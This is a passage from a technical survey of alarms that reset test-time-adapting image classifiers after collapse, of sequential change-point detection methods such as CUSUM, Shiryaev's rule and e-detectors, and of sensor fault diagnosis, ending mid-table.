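Tests on short streams can end before the second phase begins, so *RDumb* introduced a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images in each run. The images come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Every image receives two corruptions, and one fades as the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. The designers chose the severities so that an unadapted network's accuracy stays roughly constant, at about 34%, 17% or 2% depending on the difficulty level. If an adapting model's accuracy falls and stays low, harder images are therefore unlikely to be the cause.

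| Accuracy on CCC (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New μ and σ for each batch only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| RDumb (ETA with resets) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA refines Tent by skipping repetitive images and those the model is uncertain about. On an older benchmark a tenth as long, it had scored 43.8% and looked stable. Press and colleagues say a model has collapsed once its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model, even if it doesn't give the same few answers to every input. By that definition, all but one of the earlier methods collapsed. The exception, EATA, also collapsed on CCC-Medium when used with a different type of network.

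Their remedy, RDumb, returns the model to its original parameters every 1,000 batches of 64 images. In tuning runs, accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 batches, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 and 46.4% with resets every 2,000. Frequent resets discard useful adaptation, but ETA reached its best accuracy after only about 200 batches, so resetting every 1,000 lost little. Collapse is not inevitable, since Tent remained stable through 100 million images on CIFAR-10-C.

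Resetting on a fixed schedule is a sort of passive adaptation, since it ignores whether anything has gone wrong. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports that about 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, and that the model then needed 214 batches to recover.

### Resets triggered by an alarm

Lim and colleagues' alternative, Adaptive and Selective Reset, watches for predictions that concentrate on a few classes. It averages the raw class scores over a batch, converts them into one set of probabilities p̂, and calculates

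C_t = Σ p̂_c ln p̂_c

C_t is entropy with the sign reversed. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from −6.9 when the probability is spread evenly to 0 when all the probability is on one class. The rule resets the model when C_t exceeds an exponentially weighted average of its earlier values. After a reset, that average restarts at a high level to give the model time to adapt before the next alarm. The further C_t exceeds the average, the more layers the rule resets, starting from the output end, where errors tend to do damage first. A further term in the objective pulls important parameters towards averages of their earlier adapted values.

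On CCC-Hard, this raised accuracy to 22.2%, from 15.4% with scheduled resets and 12.5% with no resets. All three figures use ROID, a stronger adaptation method than Tent. The gain over scheduled resets is 6.8 percentage points, which Lim and colleagues present as 44%. The alarm accounts for only part of the gain. In a test on a single stream of CCC-Hard, the full method scored 21.4%, and keeping the alarm but resetting every layer reduced this to 16.0%. Replacing the alarm with a schedule reduced it to 17.2%, although that schedule reset the model only every 20,000 batches, twenty times RDumb's interval.

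Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, uses a more conventional detector. It keeps a running mean μ_H and standard deviation σ_H of the prediction entropy, and resets when

|H − μ_H| / σ_H > k

A second version applies the same test to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current class probabilities have moved from a reference distribution. On nine CCC-Medium streams of a million images each, RDumb averaged 41.6%, the entropy version 44.2% and the divergence version 43.8%. Most of the gain came on the fastest streams, where the entropy version added 5.7 points, compared with 0.5 on the slowest. Blending all the current parameters with the original ones, instead of replacing them, removed almost all of the gain.

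The best threshold was k = 2.5. If entropies were independent and normally distributed, they would exceed it by chance about once in 80 observations. Mishra doesn't report the number of resets, so some of the improvement may come from resetting more often rather than at better times.

*Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (St-Aubin and Shelhamer, 2026) describes a system with a safeguard against collapse. The system runs a large network and a small one side by side and combines their predictions, which takes about 25% more computation than running the large one alone. For every 256 images, it scores each network's reliability and shifts weight towards the one with the higher score. If a fast-moving average of a network's score falls far enough below a slow-moving one, the system resets that network while the other continues.

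The score is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of a table with a row of class probabilities for each image. After scaling, it is 1 if the network confidently assigns every image to a different class, about 0.06 if it confidently assigns them all to the same class, and 0.002 if it is completely undecided. The score is therefore high only when predictions are both confident and varied.

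The following accuracies are for the combined system on a long sequence of ImageNet corruptions. The control resets each network as often as the system's alarm does, but at random times.

| When the networks reset | Adapting with Tent (%) | Adapting with ETA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50.4 | 55.5 |
| At random times | 51.6 | 58.5 |
| Every 1,000 batches | 51.7 | 58.9 |
| Adaptive and Selective Reset's alarm | 54.4 | 55.8 |
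| Dynamic Duos' alarm | 54.5 | 59.8 |

Timing the resets added 2.9 points with Tent and 1.3 with ETA. With ETA, resetting at all mattered more than timing them, since even random resets added 3.0 points. The tiny lead over Adaptive and Selective Reset with Tent is not meaningful, because it depends on lower thresholds than the ones tuned on separate corruptions, which gave 54.1%.

### An alarm computed from the failing model

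All these alarms use the outputs of the model that may be failing, and some of those outputs become misleading when it fails. St-Aubin and Shelhamer measured the correlation between average confidence and true accuracy while their two networks adapted. On streams where both networks stayed healthy, the correlation was 0.89 for the large network and 0.94 for the small one. When higher learning rates made both collapse, confidence rose as accuracy fell, and the correlations became −0.68 and −0.52. An operator who tested a confidence monitor only on a healthy system would have missed this problem.

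Measures that include variety correlate better with accuracy. The nuclear norm's correlations were 0.90 and 0.94 on the healthy streams and 0.82 and 0.95 on the collapsing ones. Lim and colleagues report a correlation of magnitude 0.88 between their concentration measure and accuracy on a stream where the model collapses. St-Aubin and Shelhamer found that this correlation fell to 0.20 for the small network when it was healthy. Concentration is therefore better evidence of collapse than of smaller changes in accuracy.

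Checking the variety of predictions can raise a false alarm when the inputs themselves lack variety. If a camera sees only buses for an hour, a perfect classifier's predictions would all be "bus", and its nuclear-norm score would be about 0.06, the same as a collapsed one's. Lim and colleagues accept that nobody can separate the two cases without labels, but they argue that this matters little, because a moving average adjusts to a lasting imbalance and a needless reset does no harm. In one of their tests, a lower threshold produced more false alarms and better accuracy.

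That result does not hold generally. When St-Aubin and Shelhamer applied one of the published configurations to their large network, the rule reset the network about every four batches, and accuracy was 40.7%, barely above the 40.4% of the unadapted network. ETA without any resets reached 52.4%. The rule is sensitive because it has no margin. Once the average has come down to the current level, ordinary noise can trigger a reset, so the starting value partly determines how long the network runs before resetting. Adding a margin can lower accuracy, however. In Lim and colleagues' own test on a repeating stream, a margin of 0.01 reduced ETA's accuracy from 36.9% to 28.3%. They attribute the drop to damaged parameters entering the stored averages.

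A model can also lose accuracy without its predictions becoming concentrated. In the two-dimensional example from *RDumb*, the data are symmetrical and the decision boundary always passes through their centre, so the model assigns about half the points to each class throughout. An alarm for concentrated predictions would not go off as accuracy collapsed.

Slow damage is hard to detect by comparing a signal with its own recent average. If a score falls by d per batch and the average has step size η, the gap between them settles at d/η. With η = 0.01 and a fall of 0.02 standard deviations per batch, the gap is 2 standard deviations and never reaches a threshold of 2.5, even though the score has fallen by 20 standard deviations after 1,000 batches. St-Aubin and Shelhamer saw a similar failure in their small network, which deteriorated gradually under Tent. Their alarm came late, and the network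 scored 38.8%, against 42.0% with scheduled resets.

A second network helps only if it fails at a different time from the first. When both networks learned from their combined prediction, the alarm did no better than the schedule (56.9% against 56.8%). St-Aubin and Shelhamer suspect that the two networks deteriorated at the same time.

### Separating a changed world from a damaged model

An alarm from an adapting model may mean that the data have changed or that adaptation has damaged the model. Mishra's entropy test does not distinguish between these causes. It resets the model whether entropy rises because snow has replaced fog or falls because the model has become overconfident. A reset is the right response to damage, but after a change in the weather it may discard adaptation that would still have been useful. Similarly, Lim and colleagues measure how far the data have moved by the share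 of images on which the adapted and original models disagree, but that share also rises when the adapted model collapses.

One way to separate the causes is to hold either the model or the data fixed. If an unchanging copy of the original model starts to produce different outputs, the data must have changed, and if the adapting model's answers to a stored set of images change, the model must have changed. Running the copy requires an extra prediction for each image, which would increase Tent's computation by about half for St-Aubin and Shelhamer's large network. The copy also has to keep its original μ and σ, because recalculating them for each batch is itself a form of adaptation.

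Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, use stored images in this way. Their method keeps one input for each class and periodically reclassifies the whole set. If the model assigns more than 25% of the stored inputs to a single class, the method restores the original model. An hour of bus images does not trigger this alarm directly, because the stored set still has one input for every class.

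Their experiments also show that damage can depend on chance. They ran several methods 100 times each on images with artificial fog, updating after every image. The corruption was the same each time, but the order of the images varied. Three recent methods fell below 5% accuracy in 66, 33 and 62 of their runs, so one successful test would have been weak evidence of safety. Hwang and colleagues' method never fell below 5%, but it also uses a different training objective, so this result cannot be attributed to the alarm alone.

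The stored set depends partly on the model. A new image replaces the stored one for whichever class the model confidently predicts, so a confident mistake can enter the set. The 25% threshold detects only severe concentration, so a model that spread its wrong answers over many classes would pass. Useful adaptation also changes the answers to stored images, so a change is not always harmful. Deciding whether the model's errors have increased requires labels, or an assumption about how its outputs relate to its errors.

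## Deciding from a stream of data that something has changed

The alarms described so far for self-updating models compare the latest score with a recent average, and their designers chose the thresholds by experiment. A dead zone in a controller is cruder because it uses only the current error. In 1954 E. S. Page published a rule for factory inspection, now called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), that adds up weak evidence over many observations. Under assumptions that rarely hold exactly, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case detection delay of any rule with the same average run length.

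### Page's cumulative sum

Suppose the observations are independent, with a known probability density f₀ before the change and another known density f₁ after it. If the change came at observation k, the evidence for it by time t is the log-likelihood ratio

ln [f₁(x_k)/f₀(x_k)] + … + ln [f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t)]

Observations before k drop out, because both explanations give them the same density. Nobody knows k, so the rule uses whichever k gives the largest sum. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, show why this needs almost no computing. When a new observation arrives, every one of these sums gains the same term z_t = ln [f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t)], so the largest stays the largest. If it falls below zero, "no change yet" has become the best explanation, and the count starts again from zero. The rule is therefore

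W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + z_t), with W₀ = 0

and it raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold b. It has to store only one number.

For Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean rises from 0 to μ, the term is z = μx − μ²/2. A rule designed for a shift of 1 therefore adds x − 0.5 each time. In this invented series, the mean rises after observation 5 and the threshold is 4:

| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
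|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| x − 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

The alarm comes at observation 11, the sixth after the change. No single reading reaches 2, so a dead zone three standard deviations wide would have missed the change. The sum was last at zero after observation 5, so the estimated change point is observation 6. With this threshold, the average run length is about 340 observations.

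The rule works because the average of z is negative before the change and positive after it. The average after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀:

I = ∫ f₁(x) ln [f₁(x)/f₀(x)] dx

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one measures how much evidence against the old regime each new observation provides on average. For a shift of μ in the mean of a unit-variance Gaussian, it equals μ²/2, so a shift half as large provides a quarter of the evidence.

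### Lorden's criterion and the shortest possible delay

The delay depends partly on how far noise happens to have pushed the sum when the change comes. The alarm follows sooner if the sum is already at 3 than if it is at zero. To compare rules fairly, we have to choose which of these cases to use when measuring the delay.

Gary Lorden answered in 1971 with the worst case. Lorden's early work on the problem grew out of collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. Let T be the time of the alarm and ν the first observation from the new regime. Lorden's measure is

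sup over ν of ess sup E_ν[(T − ν + 1)⁺ | x₁, …, x_{ν−1}]

The expectation is the average delay given a change point and the history before it. The superscript + means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. The essential supremum (ess sup) takes the worst case over histories, and the outer supremum takes the worst case over change points. The aim is to minimize this worst-case delay among all rules whose average run length is at least a chosen γ.

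Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as γ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal for every γ, provided the threshold makes the average run length equal to γ. The sum can never fall below zero, so the worst moment for a change is when the sum is at zero, as it is at the start. *Quickest Change Detection* points out that a simulation of the worst case therefore only has to put the change at the first observation.

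Many statisticians consider the criterion too pessimistic. Moshe Pollak proposed averaging the detection delay over the histories in which no alarm has yet occurred, and taking the worst case only over change points. In *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, Moustakides (2008) argues that the two criteria make different assumptions about what causes the change. Pollak's assumes that the timing of the change is independent of the data observed so far. This is false if, for example, the monitor records a pump's temperature and the pump is more likely to fail after running hot. Moustakides also warns that simulations with arbitrarily chosen change points make the same assumption, and so favour rules that rely on it.

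Which rule is fastest depends on whether delay is measured in the worst case or on average. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* compares several rules by simulation, for a shift of half a standard deviation and an average run length of 1,000. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but rules derived from Bayesian reasoning were faster on average for changes that came later in the stream.

How long the delay is follows from the slope of the sum. After the change, W rises by I per observation on average, so it reaches b after about b/I observations. A threshold of b = ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ, which gives

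delay ≈ ln γ / I

Lorden also proved that no rule can do better than this in the limit of very large γ. For an average run length of 1,000, ln γ is 6.9. A shift of one standard deviation has I = 0.5, so the formula gives a delay of about 14 observations. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation has I = 0.031, and the delay is about 221. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 4.6 observations to the delay for the larger shift.

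These results weight every observation of delay equally. When damage compounds, as in a spreading fault on a power grid, a designer may prefer a penalty that grows exponentially, by a factor β per observation. H. Vincent Poor proved in 1998 that a version of CUSUM that adds the constant ln β at every step is then optimal.

### Where the delay formula breaks down

The formula describes a limit, and 1,000 is often not large enough for it to be accurate. For Gaussian data, a closer approximation takes account of the floor at zero and of how far the sum jumps past the threshold:

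γ ≈ (e^y − y − 1)/I and delay ≈ (y − 1 + e^(−y))/I, with y = b + 1.17μ

The table compares the two for an average run length of 1,000.

| Shift (standard deviations) | I | ln γ / I | Closer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 | 31 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 221 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,382 | 243 |

The simple formula overestimates the delay in every row, especially for small shifts. In the last row it gives a delay longer than the average run length, which makes no sense because the rule would usually have raised an alarm by then even without a change. Much of the error comes from setting the threshold too high. For a shift of one standard deviation, b = ln 1,000 (about 6.9) gives an average run length of about 6,400, but a threshold of 5.1 is enough for 1,000.

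The formula is more reliable for comparing thresholds than for predicting a delay. In the simulation with a shift of half a standard deviation, the delay rose linearly with ln γ, with slope 1/I, as the theory predicts. An operator can therefore use the formula to estimate how much longer detection will take if false alarms are made rarer, but simulation is a better way to estimate the total delay.

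### Probabilities instead of thresholds on evidence

CUSUM's output is a score. Albert Shiryaev's rule, from the 1960s, gives the probability that the change has already happened, but it needs a prior. In the standard version, each observation has a fixed probability ρ of being the first from the new regime. If Λ is the odds that the change has happened, each observation updates them to

Λ_t = (Λ_{t−1} + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t)

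The probability that the change has already happened is Λ/(1 + Λ). The rule raises an alarm when this probability reaches 1 − α, so the chance that the alarm is false is at most α. Shiryaev proved that a threshold on this probability gives the shortest average delay for a given chance of a false alarm, if the prior and both densities are right.

For the eleven observations above and ρ = 1%, the probability of a change is 2% after observation 5, 7% after observation 6 and 73% after observation 11. The retraining rule based on churn cost and bias cost takes these probabilities as input. The operator would retrain at observation 6 with a threshold of 5%, and at observation 11 with a threshold of 50%. This rule treats the decision as now or never, whereas Shiryaev's optimal threshold also accounts for the option to wait for another observation.

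The prior can do more of the work than the data. *Quickest Change Detection* derives an approximate delay for small α:

delay ≈ |ln α| / (I + |ln(1 − ρ)|)

For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, I is 0.005, while a prior of 1% contributes 0.010. Two thirds of the evidence would then come from the passage of time. This is reasonable if the prior reflects a known failure rate. If someone made it up, the alarm is mostly a timer. Letting ρ shrink to zero removes the prior and leaves the Shiryaev–Roberts rule:

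R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t)

It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change points, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest.

A deployed system may go through many changes, each to a regime nobody has specified. Ryan Adams and David MacKay addressed this case in 2007 with Bayesian online change-point detection. Their method tracks r, the number of observations since the last change. They call this the run length, but it is unrelated to the average run length between false alarms. For each possible r, the method keeps a probability and a simple model fitted to the last r observations. When a new observation x arrives:

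1. Each model gives the density it had predicted for x.
2. The method multiplies each probability by that density and by 1 − H, where H is the prior chance of a change, and moves it from r to r + 1.
3. It multiplies the same probabilities and densities by H, adds them up and assigns the total to r = 0.
4. It rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, updates every model with x and starts a new model from the prior.

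A learner can use the result to judge how far back its data are still relevant. If most of the probability is near r = 40, the learner should fit roughly the last 40 observations. The list of possible run lengths grows by one with each observation, so practical versions drop the improbable ones. The method does not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate, and the accuracy of its probabilities depends on its models. If the models assume Gaussian noise, for example, a single outlier can shift much of the probability towards short runs.

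### When the new regime is unknown

A designer who uses CUSUM has to say in advance what the change will look like. The next table shows the average delay when that guess is wrong. Both versions have an average run length of 1,000.

| | Actual shift of 1 | Actual shift of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed for a shift of 1** | 10 | 147 |
| **Designed for a shift of 0.25** | 16 | 83 |

Here, it is worse to design for a large shift and get a small one than the reverse. When the mean is 0.25, the terms x − 0.5 still average less than zero, so only noise can push the sum to the threshold. Wang and Xie accordingly suggest the smallest change worth detecting as one option for f₁.

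An error in the baseline has a similar effect. If the true mean before the change is 0.25 and the designer believes it is 0, the first rule raises a false alarm every 147 observations on average instead of every 1,000. A designer with little data from normal operation can easily be wrong by that much.

The generalised likelihood ratio rule avoids the guess by searching over the new regime as well as the change point. For every possible k, it finds the parameter θ that best fits the observations since k, and then takes the largest result:

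G_t = max over k and θ of Σ ln [f(x_i; θ)/f₀(x_i)], summing from i = k to t

For a shift in a Gaussian mean, the best θ is the average of the n observations from k onward, and the sum equals n × (average)²/2. On the short series, the maximum at observation 11 is 4.2, with an estimated mean of 1.18 and k = 6, which is again the true change point.

The search takes extra computing time because the best θ differs for each k, so the simple recursion no longer works. In general, the computation per observation grows with the length of the stream, so designers usually limit the search to a window of recent observations. The window must be long enough to detect the smallest change of interest, which could mean 100 or more observations for a change of a quarter of a standard deviation. Another approach keeps the CUSUM recursion and replaces the unknown θ with an estimate from earlier observations.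 Wang and Xie also cite recent algorithms that compute the full search efficiently for Gaussian means.

A detector cannot find a change that does not affect the statistic it monitors. In *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection*, Zabolotnii (2026) proves a version of this for detectors built from a list of features, such as x, x² and x³. If the old and new distributions are both symmetric about the same centre, odd powers of the deviation from that centre are useless, however many the designer includes. This happens, for example, when a sensor's symmetric noise doubles while its average stays the same.

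Earlier versions of Zabolotnii's paper reported near-perfect detection on several public data sets, but the scoring program counted a run with no alarm as a detection at the last sample. After correction, the detection rate on one set fell from 100% to 2%, and Zabolotnii withdrew the claims of superiority. A detector that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero, so a benchmark has to count missed changes separately.

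### E-detectors

Likelihood ratios need a density, and often nobody can write one down for normal operation. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, replace the density with a set 𝒫 of distributions that count as "no change", such as every distribution on a given range with an average below some limit. An e-detector for 𝒫 is a sequence of non-negative numbers M₁, M₂, …, computed from the data so far, such that

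E_P[M_τ] ≤ E_P[τ]

for every distribution P in 𝒫 and every stopping time τ. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only past and present data. In words, if nothing has changed, M cannot on average grow faster than the clock, even for someone who chooses cleverly when to look.

The guarantee on false alarms follows in one line. Raise an alarm at the first time T when M reaches 1/α. If the alarm is certain to come eventually, M_T is at least 1/α, so

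E_P[T] ≥ E_P[M_T] ≥ 1/α

If there is some chance that no alarm ever comes, the expected time to an alarm is infinite and the result still holds. The average run length is therefore at least 1/α, without simulation or approximation. A threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 observations between false alarms.

Shin and colleagues mention that their procedures have a gambling interpretation, which makes the construction easier to follow. At each observation a new gambler arrives with one dollar and starts betting that the regime has changed. While nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable. After τ observations the gamblers have brought τ dollars, so their expected total wealth is at most τ, and this total is an e-detector. If L_t is the factor by which a bet multiplies a gambler's money at time t, the total follows

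M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1)

For readings between 0 and 1 that average at most m in normal operation, one possible bet is L_t = 1 + λ(x_t − m), with λ between 0 and 1/m. When L_t is the likelihood ratio, the formula becomes the Shiryaev–Roberts rule. Tracking only the richest gambler's wealth gives CUSUM, so a threshold of ln γ on the log scale guarantees a run length of γ.

Shin and colleagues applied their method to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points difference in each regular-season game from 2010 to 2018. They defined normal as an average of −1 or worse and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten seasons. They otherwise assumed only that no game ended with a difference above 80 points. The method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. Because this is a single series that the researchers knew in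 advance, it shows how to set up the method but is weak evidence of its usual delay.

A threshold that is safe for every distribution in the set is too cautious for most of them. Even in the simplest Gaussian case, a threshold of 1,000 gives CUSUM a run length of 6,400, as above. When nobody can calibrate the threshold, Shin and colleagues recommend the version that adds up all the gamblers' money, because the sum is never smaller than its largest part and so reaches the same threshold no later. A designer who does not know the size of the change can average several e-detectors with different bets, and the result is still an e-detector.

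### What a long average run length permits

A detector with an average run length of 1,000 can still often raise false alarms early. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a rule that tosses a coin to decide whether to raise its false alarm at observation 1 or observation 7. Its average run length is 4, but half of its false alarms come at the first observation.

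E-detectors rule this out. If b is the threshold and nothing has changed, the alarm time T satisfies

P(T ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ]/b

for every stopping time σ. With b = 1,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 observations is at most 10%. Ramdas proves that the converse also holds: every alarm rule that satisfies this inequality is the threshold rule of some e-detector. This is the sense in which e-detectors are universal. Rules that control only the average run length correspond to a wider class, weak e-detectors, for which the defining inequality has to hold only at the moments when M itself first crosses a level. Averaging two weak e-detectors does not always give another.

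To prove the converse, take any alarm rule and let M be 0 before the alarm and b afterwards. The inequality makes M an e-detector, and its threshold rule is the original alarm rule. A designer therefore loses nothing by searching only among e-detectors, but the theorem does not help in finding a good one.

Some designers might want early alarms, for instance if systems often fail when first switched on. Ramdas constructs a rule with an average run length of 100 that uses a lower threshold for the first observation than for the rest. It detects an immediate shift of one standard deviation at the first observation 39% of the time, while no rule from an e-detector with threshold 100 can do so more than 9% of the time. However, its worst-case delay is longer, at 11.5 observations compared with 10.8 for a similar rule with a constant threshold.

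A stricter requirement is to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A detector that controls only the average run length may still be certain to raise one eventually. If false alarms come at a constant rate with an average run length of 1,000 observations, the chance of at least one within the first 1,000 is 63%. Confidence sequences on a model's error rate can limit the probability of any false alarm to, for example, 5% over the whole life of the system.

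In the gambling picture, the gamblers now share one dollar for all time instead of bringing a dollar each. Later gamblers must start with less, so they need more evidence to reach the threshold. Suppose gambler j starts with 1/(j(j + 1)) dollars, which adds up to one dollar in total. For a shift of one standard deviation and a 5% limit, the simple delay formula then gives these figures:

| Change comes at observation | Approximate delay |
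|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 34 |
| 1,000,000 | 61 |

The delay has no upper limit, as Shin and colleagues point out, though it grows only with the logarithm of the system's age. Which guarantee is better depends on what an alarm triggers. If a technician spends ten minutes checking each alarm, an occasional false one is acceptable and the run length is the natural measure. If an alarm permanently shuts down a plant, even one false alarm is unacceptable.

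### Dependent data and gradual change

The classical results assume that observations are independent. When neighbouring observations are correlated, CUSUM still treats each reading in a chance streak of high ones as independent evidence. For a CUSUM designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation, with its threshold set for an average run length of 1,000, a rough calculation suggests that a correlation of 0.5 between successive observations reduces the actual average to a few dozen.

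The remedy is to replace each density with the density of the new observation conditional on the earlier ones. In practice, the monitor predicts each observation from its predecessor and runs CUSUM on the prediction errors. *Quickest Change Detection* reports that, under general conditions, a Bayesian rule of this form is still optimal in the limit of few false alarms. The average evidence per observation replaces I in the delay formula. In the example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.17, so the formula's delay for a run length of 1,000 rises from 14 observations to 41. The original rule seemed faster only because it counted the same evidence more than once.

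E-detectors do not require independent readings, but during normal operation the bets must be fair or unfavourable given everything observed so far. If a high reading makes another high reading likely, the average reading after it may exceed the limit m even though the long-run average does not. A gambler could then profit without any change, and the guarantee would fail. The designer has to include this dependence in the definition of normal operation.

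Gradual change violates another assumption, that the new regime arrives all at once. Suppose the mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations with each observation. The rule designed for a shift of 1 subtracts 0.5 from each observation, so its sum does not tend to rise until observation 50. Ignoring noise, it raises an alarm at about observation 82, when the mean has moved by 0.8. The rule designed for a shift of 0.25 raises one at about observation 64. Both detection delays, counted from the start of the drift, are long because the early part of the change is too small for any rule to detect quickly.

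Both rules at least detect the drift, because they compare the data with a fixed baseline rather than a moving average that could absorb it. E-detectors tolerate some drift. The data's distribution can vary within a set that counts as normal, and evidence of a change builds up after it leaves that set. The designer has to decide how much drift is acceptable, which is easier to discuss with an operator than an exact density.

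### Many streams at once

A hospital or a data centre may monitor hundreds of streams. If 100 independent streams each have a CUSUM with an average run length of 1,000 observations between false alarms, the whole system raises a false alarm about every 10 observations. To raise the system's average run length to 1,000, each stream needs one of about 100,000. For a shift of one standard deviation, this increases the detection delay from 10 observations to about 20.

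If one event affects many streams, combining them detects it much faster. Information from independent streams adds up, so a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 100 streams supplies 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 per observation, the same as a shift of a full standard deviation in one stream. A monitor designed in advance for that pattern would detect it in about 10 observations, compared with 243 for a monitor with a single stream. A simple method is to run a CUSUM on each stream and raise an alarm when the sum of the CUSUM statistics passes a threshold. This also works reasonably well when the change reaches different streams at different times.

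Usually nobody knows which streams will change. A complete search would consider every subset, and 100 streams have about 10³⁰ of them. Not knowing the sizes of the shifts also lengthens the delay. For K unknown sizes, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* gives a lower bound that adds (K/2) ln ln γ, plus a constant, to ln γ in the numerator of the delay formula. With γ = 1,000 and K = 100, the extra term is 97, compared with 6.9 for ln γ. These are limiting results and the exact figures mean little at such a short run length, but not knowing the pattern of change can clearly add more delay than avoiding false alarms does.

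The same survey tests six methods on 100 simulated streams. The change affected 1, 25, 50 or all 100 of them, and the total information was always 0.5. Methods that discount weak evidence from individual streams were fastest when few streams changed, because they do not add up noise from the unchanged streams. When most streams changed, a method that estimates all the shifts together and pulls the estimates towards a common value was fastest. The generalised likelihood ratio rule performed about equally well throughout, but it was not the best choice for very concentrated or very widespread changes. An operator who expects both single-sensor faults and system-wide changes could run one method of each kind, but both would need a higher threshold.

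When streams change separately and each alarm leads to its own repair, the proportion of alarms that are false may matter more than how often false alarms occur. Statisticians call the expected proportion the false discovery rate. Shiryaev's rule makes it easy to control. If each stream's alarm goes off when the probability of a change in that stream reaches 90%, at most about 10% of the alarms will be false, provided the priors are right. Without priors, a guarantee that holds for every possible set of change points must also hold when nothing ever changes. Every alarm is then false, so the guarantee limits the probability of ever raising one. The known methods with such a guarantee raise their thresholds over time, so they can take very long to detect a late change.

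## Telling a broken sensor from a changed world: fault detection and isolation

CUSUM and similar rules can show that a stream of readings has changed, but not why. If a thermometer that used to read about 10 degrees starts to read 14, the sum climbs in the same way whether the room has warmed or the thermometer has failed. A system that adapts to a failed thermometer learns the wrong temperature and erases the evidence of the failure. After 60 observations, an exponentially weighted average with step 0.05 predicts the faulty readings to within 0.2 degrees, so the prediction error no longer shows that anything is wrong.

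Control engineers call the search for what went wrong "fault diagnosis." *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) divides it into detecting that something is wrong, isolating the component responsible, estimating the size of the fault, and limiting its effects, for example by reconfiguring the controller.

The usual method uses a model to predict what each sensor should report. The monitor subtracts the prediction from the reading to get a residual, then applies a statistical test to check whether the residual is too large to be noise. It infers which component is faulty from the pattern of large and small residuals. The model can be as simple as a second instrument. On the X-15's last flight, the difference between the telemetry and radar altitudes was a residual, though ground control did not act on it.

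### Three thermometers

Suppose three thermometers in one room read 10.0, 10.1 and 14.0 degrees, and working thermometers rarely differ by more than 0.5 degrees. The table compares the differences between the readings with the pattern each fault would produce.

| | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed difference** | 0.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Thermometer 1 faulty | large | large | small |
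| Thermometer 2 faulty | large | small | large |
| Thermometer 3 faulty | small | large | large |

The observations match the last row, so thermometer 3 is faulty. Each row is a fault signature, the pattern of residuals that a particular fault produces. Engineers call this way of using identical sensors "voting". It assumes that only one sensor has failed. If thermometers 1 and 2 had failed in the same way, perhaps because they share a power supply, they could have produced these same readings, and the rule would wrongly identify thermometer 3, the only one that works, as faulty.

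Two thermometers can show that there is a fault, but not which one has it. If they read 10.1 and 14.0, a fault in either could explain the large difference. The sign of the difference only narrows the possibilities to the first reading too low or the second too high.

If the readings of all three thermometers rise together from 10 to 14, the differences between them stay small. Either the room has warmed or a common fault has affected all three thermometers equally, and no calculation on these readings can tell which. The operator needs other information, such as the heating log, a reading from an instrument that works on a different principle, or a report from someone who has checked the room.

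### Physical models in place of spare sensors

A third sensor adds cost and weight, and it may share the faults of the other two. Analytical redundancy replaces it with a known relation between different quantities. Chow (1980), in *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, uses the relation between a vehicle's velocity v and its acceleration a, measured every T seconds:

v(k+1) = v(k) + T a(k)

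The monitor can turn this relation into a residual in three ways, and the choice determines what a fault looks like in the residual. It can compare each velocity reading with the previous one plus T a. It can predict velocity open-loop, starting from one reading and adding T a at each step. Or it can correct that running prediction after each reading by a fraction h of the residual, as a filter does.

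| Residual | Velocity sensor starts to read b too high | Accelerometer starts to read β too high |
|---|---|---|
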